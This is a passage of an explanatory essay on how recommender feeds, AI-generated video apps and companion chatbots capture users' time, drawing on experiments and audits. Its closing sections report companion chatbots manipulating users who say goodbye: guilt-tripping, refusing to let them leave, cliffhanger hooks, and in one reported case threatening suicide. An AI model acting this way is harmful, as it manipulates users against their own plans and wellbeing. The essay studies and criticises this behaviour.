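The experiment had 22,722 participants and a control group, which makes it much stronger evidence than the regret reports. Its weak point is the definition of a bad recommendation. Research assistants compared 44,434 pairs of videos, and a model estimated the similarity of the rest of the 163 million pairs. Mozilla concedes that rejecting one video doesn't necessarily mean rejecting its whole topic, and that people may have chosen to watch similar videos afterwards.

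Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, got a very different result using automated accounts. Each account watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from its recommendations. Pressing "not interested" removed 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the home page on average, but had little effect on those shown beside a playing video. The accounts pressed the button persistently and had no other habits for YouTube to learn from, whereas real people press it once and carry on watching. In an accompanying survey of 300 American adults, 44% did not know the button existed.

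The controls can work for people willing to make the effort, but few are. Only 6,147 of Mozilla's participants, about 27%, rejected even one video during the study, although all of them had installed software for that purpose.

### Facebook gives up 50 million hours

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would show people more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and media. The feed would aim for "meaningful social interactions". He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but to find that time more valuable.

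Three weeks later he told investors that Facebook had reduced the time people spent on it by roughly 50 million hours a day. This was about 5% of the total, or around two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. The reduction came from showing fewer viral videos in the last months of 2017, although accounts of the episode often attribute it to the new emphasis on friends. It did not obviously cost the company money at the time, since revenue that quarter was 47% higher than a year earlier. A company can evidently reduce the time people spend on its product and still grow, at least while advertisers are paying more for the time that remains.

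In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents, copied by former employee Frances Haugen, which showed that Facebook's friends-and-family change used a points system to define a meaningful interaction. A like was worth one point, a reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty, with adjustments for how close the people were. Before those adjustments, a political provocation with 20 likes and ten long comments earns 320 points, twice as many as a holiday photograph with 100 likes and two long comments.

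Facebook's own researchers warned that the system was rewarding outrage, and political parties in Europe told the company that they had turned to more negative messages because of it. The documents also suggest a more self-interested motive for the change, as people had been commenting and posting less and managers wanted to reverse this. Facebook replied that political divisions had been growing since long before its ranking change. That may well be true, but it doesn't justify the metric. Although the new metric had a more flattering name, the company had moved from maximising one kind of engagement towards maximising another.

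Little of Facebook's 2018 feed remains. In a US antitrust ruling in November 2025, Judge James Boasberg found that people spend only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at content from friends. They spend most of the rest on videos and posts that the recommender picks from elsewhere. A few weeks before the ruling, Zuckerberg had told investors that better recommendations had increased time on Facebook by 5% in a quarter. The company presented this increase as an improvement for users, as it had done with an earlier 5% fall.

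Meta says it now ranks posts by predicting how people will respond to them and what they will find valuable, with help from surveys. In January 2026 its engineers described a survey that asks people watching Reels, its short videos, how well a video matches their interests. Less than half of the videos picked out by the older rules, which were based on behaviour such as likes and watch time, were of real interest to viewers. A model trained on the survey answers did better, and in a large live test it raised viewers' ratings and increased total engagement by about 5%.

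This benefits people who were seeing videos they didn't care about. But the survey measures whether a video suits the viewer, not whether the viewer wanted to be watching videos at that hour. Someone who loves cooking will truthfully give a cooking video the top rating at one in the morning, even if they had wanted to be asleep by then.

### What happened when Facebook stopped ranking

The simplest alternative to a ranked feed is to show the newest posts first. During the American election of 2020, Andrew Guess and other academics working with Meta tested this on more than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users who had agreed to take part. For three months, randomly chosen participants had a chronological feed and the others kept the usual one.

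The results appeared in *Science* in 2023. Participants with the ranked Facebook feed spent 73% more time on the service than the average American user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut their time by about 21% (1.37/1.73 ≈ 0.79). On Instagram, the figures were 107% and 84%, a cut of about 11%. People with the chronological Instagram feed spent some of that time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

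On Facebook, the chronological feed contained about half as much uncivil language but more political content, and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds from a low level. The chronological feed had no significant effect on how polarised participants were or how much they knew about politics.

But the comparison group may not have been typical. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Meta introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, during the experiment. The ranked feed therefore probably contained less misinformation than usual, which would make the chronological feed look worse by comparison.

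It is also unclear whether the people who spent a fifth less time on Facebook were better off. A chronological feed removes the ranking that makes people stay, which also finds the posts they would most like to see. In the two-selves model, sessions get shorter when items are less moreish or less valuable, but only making them less moreish helps the user. Moehring and colleagues add that chronological feeds reward spam-like behaviour. An account that posts every hour takes up 24 times as many places as a friend who posts once a day.

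### X and the unregretted second

Smitha Milli and colleagues asked users which posts they wanted. In February 2023, when X was still called Twitter, they collected the posts that the ranking algorithm had put at the top of each participant's feed, along with the newest posts from accounts the participant followed. Participants rated both sets. Immorlica and colleagues used this survey to test their clickbait model.

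Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, but this was not true of political posts. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological set, and 46% were hostile to the other side, compared with 38%. When the researchers re-ranked the posts by what participants said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but people might also have seen more posts that agreed with them. The audit, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, concerns single posts, so it can't show how long people wanted to stay on the platform.

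In January 2025 Elon Musk, who bought Twitter (now X) in 2022, wrote that X aimed to maximise "unregretted user-seconds". He complained that negative posts were increasing the time people spent there, but not the time they didn't regret. This target is almost the same as the regret test, but X has not explained how it measures regret.

In the weights that X released in 2023, a predicted like counted for 0.5 points and a predicted reply for 13.5, so one reply counted as much as 27 likes, whether it was friendly or angry. The code that X published in January 2026 predicts actions such as likes, replies, time spent on a post, blocks and reports, then adds up the predictions using weights. It does not predict regret, and X redacted the weights, as PPC Land notes.

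Switching the ranking off may not undo its effects either. In *Nature* in 2026, Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported a 2023 experiment in which nearly 5,000 American users of X had either a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Moving people to the ranked feed increased their engagement and shifted some of their political opinions to the right, but moving people off it had no comparable effect. This was partly because the ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following afterwards, so posts from those accounts still appeared in their chronological feeds.

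### Can surveys replace engagement?

Surveys are the most promising alternative to behavioural data because they ask users directly about their satisfaction. Their most obvious weakness is that hardly anyone answers them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes explicit satisfaction signals as extremely sparse and finds that most methods still use behavioural data to fill the gaps.

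A model can predict how people who didn't answer a survey would have answered, but it learns from those who did. Suppose 1,000 people watch a video and half of them are satisfied. If 3% of the satisfied viewers answer the survey and 1% of the others do, the company would receive 15 good ratings and 5 bad ones, and would conclude that 75% of viewers were satisfied. YouTube checks its predictions against survey answers that it kept out of the training, but this would not reveal the error, because those answers come from the same unrepresentative group.

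Valued watchtime also relies on ratings of individual videos, which can miss regret about a whole session. A viewer can give four stars to each of twelve videos and still regret the two hours they took, yet the metric would count both hours as valued. It would also credit a pleasant hour-long video with six times as much value as an excellent ten-minute one. Asking viewers the next morning about the whole session would come closer to measuring the time they feel they lost, though they may remember it badly.

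Creators can also game a survey. They already ask for likes, and could just as easily ask for high star ratings or end each video by flattering viewers. They would find it harder to influence a survey sent to a random sample of viewers some time later. The company has more scope to game the survey than creators do, because it chooses the question, when to ask it and how much weight to give the answers.

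The Knight-Georgetown Institute considers the settings users choose to be the most robust guide to long-term value, but accepts that only a fraction of people use them. It suggests that platforms could also bring small groups of users together to deliberate about what the feed should serve. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes an experiment by researchers working with Meta in which Facebook's ranking responds to volunteers' feedback over several months.

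Such trials need to be long because the recommender learns from the changes researchers make. Luo and colleagues followed users for two months and found that bedtime reminders eventually increased late-night viewing. They argue that ordinary tests miss these delayed reactions. A survey or a "not interested" button also produces new data, which the recommender may use to make the feed more attractive without making it easier to leave.

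Even a good survey won't change a feed if the company overrules the results. In 2020 the *New York Times* reported that Facebook had trained a model to recognise posts that users considered "bad for the world". Demoting those posts worked, but people opened Facebook less often, so the company adopted a weaker version that did not reduce visits.

That trade-off may partly reflect companies' impatience. Facebook's analysts wrote in 2022 that when they sent people fewer notifications, visits fell at first but after about a year had risen above their old level. If the same is true of ranking, some companies are wasting their users' time for a gain that will not last. Where it is not, a company that acts on its surveys will have to accept fewer hours of use, as Facebook briefly did in 2018.

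## Feeds of AI-generated video

A company can only fill its feed with videos that somebody has made, and video generators make them easier to produce. A clip that used to need a camera, a location and an afternoon now needs a written prompt and a few minutes of computing, so one person can post as many as their computing budget allows. Some producers have automated almost all of the work. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an investigation of TikTok and Instagram, uses the term "agentic slop" for the automated research, creation and distribution of AI slop, a derogatory term for careless, low-quality AI material.

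Cheaply generated bad videos don't waste viewers' time unless the recommender shows them. Generators also make good videos cheaper, so a teacher can now animate a lesson she could never have afforded to have a studio produce. A recommender that had new videos generated to fit a particular viewer's responses would be a bigger change than cheaper production.

### Videos made to order

The closest working example is in advertising. *Recommendation as Generation* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese company whose short-video platform has more than 400 million daily users. The recommender predicts a user's interests and expresses them as two sets of codes, one for subject matter and one for style, pace and mood. A language model turns the codes and some product details into a shot-by-shot script. AI agents then plan the pictures, sound and effects, and use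 video generators to produce them. In one example, the system made an advertisement to suit a woman aged 25 to 34 who was interested in baby care and good-value shopping.

The engineers trained the system with a reward that works roughly like this:

reward = user feedback − penalty for a poor match with the user's interests − penalty for poor quality

User feedback includes clicks, likes, purchases and the engagement that a ranking model predicts. Each penalty falls to zero once a video reaches a set standard, after which only more feedback can raise the reward. If a company used the same method for entertainment, with watch time as the feedback, the generator would learn to make whatever kept people watching longest, as long as it looked good and suited their tastes. In the terms of the two-selves model, the reward would be the same whether the videos became more valuable or merely more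 moreish.

The system raised advertising revenue by 1.87% compared with a strong recommender that only picked existing advertisements. Using the new codes to pick existing advertisements had already raised revenue by 0.90%, which leaves about 0.96% for everything else, including the generated videos (1.0187/1.0090 ≈ 1.0096). Cheng and colleagues nevertheless credit the 1.87% gain to generation. Revenue also doesn't measure lost time, since an advertisement that suits the viewer may shorten a search for the product.

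Kuaishou also makes its videos in advance and stores them, because predicting someone's interests takes about a tenth of a second but making a video takes about three minutes. If no stored video fits, the system shows the nearest match and adds the missing video to a queue to be made. Two people with the same predicted interests can get the same video, so each video is tailored more to a type of viewer than to an individual.

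Cost is another obstacle. The invented app from the first section earns 15 cents from an hour of viewing. An hour holds 120 clips of 30 seconds, so a clip made for a single viewer would have to cost less than an eighth of a cent for the app to make a profit. A clip that a million people watch can cost far more. Advertisements can earn more per view than the app does, which may be why video made for individual viewers has started in advertising.

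*NextAds* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes going further by using each viewer's feedback to keep refining video advertisements as they are shown. Nobody has yet shown a working feed that invents entertainment for one person and adjusts it to that person's reactions, though falling costs would make one easier to build.

Generative AI can also increase viewing without making any videos. *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (2024) reports a randomised experiment in which a short-video platform gave some creators AI-written titles. Watch time rose by 0.9%, apparently because the titles helped the recommender match videos to viewers, although they were often worse than human-written ones. Practical videos did about 3% worse than entertaining ones in relative terms. The experiment can't show whether viewers welcomed the extra watch time.

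### Vibes and Sora

In September 2025 Meta and OpenAI each launched a feed in which every video was AI-generated. Meta's feed, Vibes, began as a free feature of its Meta AI chatbot app. Users could make a video from a prompt, or "remix" someone else's by changing its style or adding music, and post the result to Vibes, Instagram or Facebook. Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) presented the feed as a source of creative inspiration and promised that it would "become more personalized over time", but did not say what the ranking would optimise for.

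OpenAI said much more about Sora, which was a separate app. According to *OpenAI and Meta launch social video apps*, users could make a limited number of 10-second clips, while ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, could make unlimited 20-second clips. Users could also put themselves in a video and let others use their likeness. *OpenAI staff grapples with the company’s social media push* quotes the launch announcement, which listed "doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and RL-sloptimized feeds" among OpenAI's concerns. RL is reinforcement learning, the kind of reward-based training that Kuaishou used. OpenAI also said it was not optimising for time spent.

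OpenAI wrote in *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) that the Sora feed aimed to favour "creativity and active participation, not passive scrolling". Users could tell the feed what they were in the mood for, and parents could turn off personalisation or control continuous scrolling for teenagers. The rules allowed OpenAI to remove low-quality videos made mainly as engagement bait. But most of the signals available for ranking were familiar ones, such as views, likes, comments and follower counts. The ranking could also use remixes and, unless users switched it off, their ChatGPT history. OpenAI gave no weights for these signals, so outsiders could not tell whether a remix counted for much more than a view.

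Users can also lose time to a video app that aims to encourage creativity. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* reports that people who loved the app browsed the feed, but that the real attraction was "losing surprisingly large amounts of time making content". Making a clip is more deliberate than letting the next one play, and many people would call it a hobby. But someone who meant to make one clip before bed and made fifteen has still spent longer than they planned, and a ranking system that favours participation would count that as a success.

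Sora was briefly popular. Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs*, citing the analytics firm Appfigures, reports 100,000 downloads on the first day, when the app was invitation-only, and more than a million soon afterwards. By January 2026 the app had dropped out of the top 100 on the American iPhone app store. EcomCrew's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Six Months After Its Viral Launch* puts downloads at about 3.3 million in November 2025 and 1.1 million in February 2026, with total in-app sales of only about $2.1 million. These figures cover downloads and sales, so they don't show how long people watched.

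OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. The app and website shut on 26 April, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 24 September as the closing date for other developers' access to the model. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) points to Sora's use of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget that the research team would keep working on simulating the world, to help robots with physical tasks (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026).

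Sora's closure is weak evidence about whether people want AI-made video. The fall in downloads suggests that the novelty wore off for many, but an app can be enjoyable and still cost too much to run. Showing a popular clip again costs an ordinary feed little, whereas generating each new clip used OpenAI's scarce computing power. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) describes the app as an attempt to win attention, and potentially advertising money, from TikTok, YouTube and Meta. Sora closed before advertisers were paying for users' time, so it is unknown whether OpenAI would have kept to its stated aims once they were.

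Vibes has outlasted it. In February 2026 Meta was testing a separate Vibes app, first in Brazil and Mexico according to Social Media Today, and reported "strong early traction". TechCrunch's *Meta tests a standalone app for its AI-generated 'Vibes' videos* adds that Meta would not give figures but said use of Meta AI had kept growing since the launch. People use Meta AI for many other things, so this growth is weak evidence about use of the video feed. Meta's help pages describe Vibes as an app and a website that are not yet available everywhere.

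### Counting slop on YouTube

Most people come across AI-made video in ordinary feeds, not in apps devoted to it. To estimate how much of it a new user sees, Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, opened a new YouTube account in 2025 for its *AI Slop Report* and went through the first 500 Shorts in the feed. It classed 104 (21%) as AI-generated and 165 (33%) as "brainrot", meaning compulsive, nonsensical, low-quality video, which is often but not always AI-made. Neither kind appeared among the first 16 videos.

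The 21% figure covers AI-generated videos of any quality. Kapwing defines slop as careless, low-quality material distributed to farm views and subscriptions or to sway political opinion, but it publishes no rules for deciding which videos qualify. A viewer often can't tell from a clip how much care went into it or why someone posted it. Coverage soon dropped the distinction between AI-generated video and slop, as in The Decoder's headline *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*. The percentages for AI-generated video and brainrot can't be added together, because a video can be both.

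If the 500 videos were a random sample, the 21% would have a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because all the videos came from one account, and recommendations depend on what an account watches. If a researcher lingers on one video, the recommender may show several more like it. A new account is also unusual because YouTube has no data yet on its owner's tastes. A more reliable count would use many accounts in several countries and have two people classify each video independently.

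Kapwing also counted successful channels, without using that account, by looking through the 100 top trending YouTube channels in every country. It found 20 AI slop channels on Pakistan's list, 11 on South Korea's and nine on the US list. The South Korean channels had 8.45 billion views in total. An Indian channel about a realistic monkey in human situations had 2.07 billion, and Kapwing estimates that it earns $4.25 million a year, or around $8,000 for each of its just over 500 videos. The estimate assumes an average payment per view and that the channel carries advertising, so it could be far off, but even a tenth of that $8,000 would probably cover the cost of making a short AI clip many times over. According to the journalist Max Read, cited by The Decoder, most producers live in middle-income countries such as India, Kenya and Vietnam, where a channel might earn more than the typical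 wage.

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, told *Wired*, in an interview that Kapwing quotes, that a video's share of AI-generated content did not determine its quality, and that what mattered was that "it was done by a human being". The first point is reasonable, and the second would seem to count against fully automated accounts. YouTube also has a commercial reason to restrict those accounts because, according to Kapwing, it worries that advertisers will object to appearing beside slop.

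The share of AI-generated videos in a feed is also a poor guide to the share of viewing time they take up. A viewer who recognises each of the 104 AI-generated videos and swipes it away after three seconds spends about five minutes on them in total, compared with about 35 minutes for someone who watches each for 20 seconds. Kapwing counted videos, not viewing time, so its figures are consistent with either case.

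Poor AI-written documents at work, sometimes called "workslop", waste time in a different way, because the reader can't swipe past them. If an employee saves an hour by having a chatbot write a ten-page report, and eight colleagues each spend 15 minutes finding out that it contains almost nothing, the office loses two hours to save one. Nobody optimised the report for engagement, and its readers would have preferred a shorter one. This is closer to Simon's point that most of the burden of information falls on the people who receive it. The remedy is for the sender to check and shorten the report, which would do nothing about a video feed.

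### Is AI-made video worth less?

Some viewers enjoy AI-generated video. Stratechery's writer found the fantastical landscapes and beautiful faces on Vibes "calming and inspiring" and compared their appeal to that of Apple's video screensavers, but admitted that almost everyone else felt differently. The monkey channel's two billion views don't show whether its viewers enjoyed the videos, and the same would be true of a channel run without AI.

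Knowing that AI made something may change how people judge it, though the evidence comes mostly from news, posts and fiction. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews earlier research, including a finding by Wittenberg and colleagues that labels stating only that AI made a post had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it. Labels that warned of misleading content were better suited to discouraging sharing. The review also cites Altay and Gilardi, who linked readers' distrust of headlines labelled as AI-made to an assumption that AI had done all the work. If these findings also hold for video, a plain "AI-generated" label may be unfair to someone who spent a week on a film and used AI only for the backgrounds, and may do little to help viewers avoid videos they would regret watching.

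*Know Your Author* (2026) examines enjoyment more directly, using short stories labelled as AI-written, labelled as human-written, or left unlabelled. The typical estimate of how long a story took to write was about 20 times higher among readers who saw the human label than among those who saw the AI label. Within each group, readers who imagined more effort also enjoyed the story somewhat more, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.37. If the AI label had also reduced enjoyment, the correlation across all 234 readers should have been at least as high. It was 0.29, about what one would expect if the label made almost no difference to average enjoyment. Readers may therefore believe that a story took much less effort and like it just as well, though a short story requires more patience than a ten-second clip.

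The most useful experiment on AI-generated video would measure how long people choose to watch and whether they regret it, but nobody seems to have run it yet. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) compared people's eye movements across 40 real and 40 AI-generated videos, but its participants were paid to watch in a laboratory for half an hour, so it could not measure either.

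A platform could test whether AI-made videos waste users' time by hiding them from a random half of its users for a month and asking both halves each morning about the previous night's viewing. If the group without them watched less and was happier with the time spent, the videos had probably been taking time that viewers would rather have kept. If that group watched less and was less satisfied, many viewers had probably been enjoying the videos.

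## Companion chatbots that keep users from leaving

Companies sell companion chatbots as friends, partners or characters rather than as tools for tasks. Unlike a video feed, a companion chatbot writes everything for a single user, including the reply to "goodbye". Goodbyes are useful to researchers because a user who says one has just announced a plan to stop, so researchers don't have to ask afterwards what the user intended.

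### Six ways to answer a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, since they can just close the app. In three sets of real conversations, the share with a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%. Among the longest conversations, it was more than half.

The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. The language model GPT-4o played the user, although the abstract describes 1,200 "real farewells". In each conversation, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot, and then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged which replies were manipulative.

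The share was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and 0% on Flourish. Flourish is a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a commercial one. The researchers' average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to 31%.

The manipulative replies fell into six kinds. The most common suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressed the user to answer a question, or hinted at something the user would miss. In some, the chatbot refused to let the user go, for instance by describing itself grabbing the user's arm. A few carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

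Some of these replies may be part of a story the user wanted. The researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and other users created most of the characters on Character.AI. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied 2,468 character descriptions from Character.AI and found many intimate roleplays in which the character has power over the user, as a mafia boss or a kidnapper might. Refusing to let the user leave is consistent with a kidnapper's role.

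*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test that looks for engagement hooks in chatbot replies, ignores hooks when the user has explicitly asked for a companion. That exception seems too broad, because someone who asks for a companion has not asked for one that objects when they say they are going to bed. Scripted villains can't explain the result for Replika either, because it gives each user a single supportive companion.

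### How much longer people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot they had built on GPT-4. Participants then had to send a goodbye, and were randomly assigned to receive either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. They could then press a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

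| Kind of reply | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Something to miss ("I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Refusal to let go | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Hurt feelings ("I exist solely for you") | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
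| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined two kinds. Because people were assigned replies at random, the extra time can be attributed to the replies.

The paper's headline figure of "up to 14×" more engagement refers to messages. The largest difference in time was 82 seconds. Combining the experiment with the mix of replies in the audit gives an average loss of roughly 15 seconds per goodbye on the five apps that used these tactics. Someone who said goodbye three times would lose less than a minute a day, and someone who closed the app without saying goodbye would lose nothing. These replies are a clear case of attention-capture design, but they can't account for the hours that some users say they lose.

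Participants had only just met Jessie and had already done the chatting they were paid for, so the experiment could understate the effect on real users, who may have known their companion for a year. It could also overstate how much of the effect comes from manipulation, because "Goodbye and take care" closes a conversation while the other replies invite an answer. Comparing these replies with a friendly but harmless question would have shown how many of those seconds people spent only because they had something to reply to.

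A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether the effect of the "one more thing" reply depends on rapport. The reply kept people chatting about as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

### Staying without enjoying it

The extra time might have been a benefit if people had stayed because they were having fun. To find out why they stayed, De Freitas and colleagues asked participants to rate the curiosity, guilt and anger they had felt just after the chatbot's reply, and how enjoyable they had expected more conversation to be. The researchers then estimated how much of the extra engagement each of these could explain.

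Curiosity helped to explain why people stayed after the "one more thing" reply. Anger helped to explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words after all five manipulative replies, but not why they stayed longer, probably because annoyed people write a quick retort and leave. Guilt and enjoyment did not help to explain any of these effects. In the second experiment, the "one more thing" reply raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and barely changed expected enjoyment.

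The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One person wrote "You have been more than enough", and another wrote "You can't stop me".

In the two-selves model, a reply like this adds moreishness without adding value. But curiosity has some value, and someone who stays a minute to hear the one more thing may be glad they did. The researchers did not ask about regret, and their results fit the plan and bypass tests better than the regret test.

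The evidence on motives is also weaker than the evidence on time. The researchers randomised only the replies, and people reported their feelings only after the conversation ended. The result for guilt is weak evidence about long relationships, as the researchers acknowledge, since few people feel guilty about leaving a stranger after 15 minutes.

People who have used a companion for longer describe guilt. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) quotes research on Replika users who felt "guilt and shame" about deleting or neglecting their chatbot. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them into continuing conversations and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested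 breaking up. The study shows that the pressure can go well beyond one awkward goodbye, but not how common this is. The sample was small, and the researchers approached some participants because they had posted about their experiences.

### What the tactics cost the company

Manipulative replies can also drive users away. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a short exchange on an invented app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral reply, 60 after one that pressed the user to answer, 70 after one that expressed hurt feelings and 74 after one that refused to let the user go. The last two replies also made people much more inclined to warn others about the app and to think the company deserved to be sued.

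The "one more thing" reply did not significantly change people's intention to quit (43) compared with the neutral reply, although they recognised it as more manipulative. The tactic that kept people longest was therefore also one of the safest for the company.

The participants were strangers reacting to a few lines of text, and people who say they intend to quit may not do so. Still, the results suggest that a company that ran a test long enough to count departures would find a commercial reason to drop messages that plead with users or describe grabbing their arm, but not those that end on a cliffhanger.

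De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether these replies came from developers' instructions, from training that rewarded engagement, or from a side effect of training. A language model trained on many romances might produce a clingy goodbye without anyone intending it, though the company would still be responsible for leaving that behaviour in.

### Users who lose whole days

Some users report much larger losses. Kieserman and colleagues read 2,078 Reddit posts about Character.AI, 830 of them from discussions of addiction. One user had averaged almost seven hours a day, "thinking it was a magic cure" for loneliness, and ended up lonelier. Another used the app in every break and had skipped classes for it. Several posted screen-time records showing 19 hours or more in a day, though these presumably include time when the app was open and nobody was typing.

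Shen and colleagues found three patterns in the 334 Reddit entries discussed earlier. Of these, 125 described escapist roleplay, in which people become absorbed in stories and characters they create. Another 86 described emotional attachment to a chatbot as a friend or partner. Only 13 described an endless chain of questions, mostly to assistants such as ChatGPT. The researchers could not assign the rest to a type.

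Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts, 32% a conflict with school, work or other parts of life, and 23% failed attempts to cut down. The failed attempts suggest a self-control problem. But the percentages describe people worried enough to post, and the accounts can't show that the chatbot caused the trouble. Many of the roleplayers said they had long daydreamed excessively, and some of those who grew attached to a companion were already lonely.

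Companion chatbots seem to hold users partly because their stories and relationships never have to end. A user can restart a story, branch it or open another chat with a different version of the same character. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of how people experience the loss of a companion, found that platforms treat these relationships as indefinite by default and make no provision for endings. Shen and colleagues report that Character.AI's account-deletion screen warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared".

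### Does more companionship mean a worse life?

The best long-term evidence comes from *Living with AI Companions*, for which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how far the chatbot had become part of each user's daily life, and how much the user turned to it for companionship and confided in it.

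Heavy use tended to last. People who used the chatbot more intensively at the start were more likely to use it for companionship a year later, even after accounting for how much they had already used it that way. Those who were still heavily involved at the second survey had slightly lower well-being than their earlier answers would have predicted.

Time with other people accounted for much of this link. Users one standard deviation above average in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person. One standard deviation more in-person time was associated with well-being about 0.15 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives a tiny difference in well-being, about 0.025 standard deviations.

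These findings don't establish cause. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, when they also measured well-being, so they can't tell whether chatbots reduced time with friends or people with fewer friends turned to chatbots. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and the most intensive users were less likely to do so. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but only as far as their data allowed. Chen and Hiniker cite stronger evidence of displacement from a randomised trial, in which some groups' investment in an AI companion drew time and energy away from other people.

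If displacement is real, it also harms the user's friends. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone spends an evening with a chatbot instead of a friend, the friend misses out on that time together too. A television series can also take time away from friends, though two people can watch it together.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, by their own or their families' account. The logs held 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with ChatGPT rather than a companion app. A language model labelled each message, and in a sample its labels agreed with those of human readers 78% of the time.

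After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. Conversations also ran longer after the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient. These are correlations, and the causation could easily run the other way, since people who plan to talk for a long time have more time to become romantic. The chatbot also often followed the user's lead. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do so within the next three messages. Randomly removing the chatbot's romantic replies, as De Freitas and colleagues did with goodbyes, would show whether they prolong conversations.

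### Comfort, stories and worse habits

Some people benefit from these apps. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which companions reduced loneliness or gave emotional support. De Freitas and colleagues report the same from earlier work, and attribute the relief mainly to people feeling heard. In one part of that work, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. A lonely person might therefore benefit from a companion that lets them leave after 15 minutes.

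Other users value the stories. In the posts that Kieserman and colleagues read, people used Character.AI to get past writer's block, continue a favourite series or play out scenes with characters who could surprise them. One called the platform "a godsend" for roleplay. A user can spend four hours this way without the time counting as wasted by any test.

The alternatives test also favours the chatbot in some cases, because users do not necessarily spend time away from a companion on friends or sleep. One user was grateful to Character.AI for moving them away from "other addictions that actually cause harm". Another complained that the characters had become dull, and reported getting bored after a few messages and switching between social media apps.

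Some people can spend that time on something they like better. Shen and colleagues looked at how users had tried to cut down. Stopping outright, often by deleting the app, helped in 13 of 28 cases. Among roleplayers, taking up a hobby or a similar activity without AI, such as writing or drawing, helped in 18 of 19 cases. Of the users who tried seeing more of other people, it helped all four who were attached to a companion but none of the three roleplayers. The numbers are small, and people who have found something that works are probably keener to post about it. But the results suggest that many roleplayers wanted the stories and could enjoy them elsewhere.

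### Break reminders and the right to leave

Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027. Much of their content concerns suicide and sexual material, but some of it concerns users' time.

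New York's first law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to "interrupt extended use" (*Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, the governor's announcement, reposted by Flack Broadcasting). In practice, a company must remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human, the radio station WSHU (2025) reported. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires reminders for children at the same interval, according to TechInformed's *California passes SB 243 first child safety rules for AI chatbots*. Those reminders must also suggest a break (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026).

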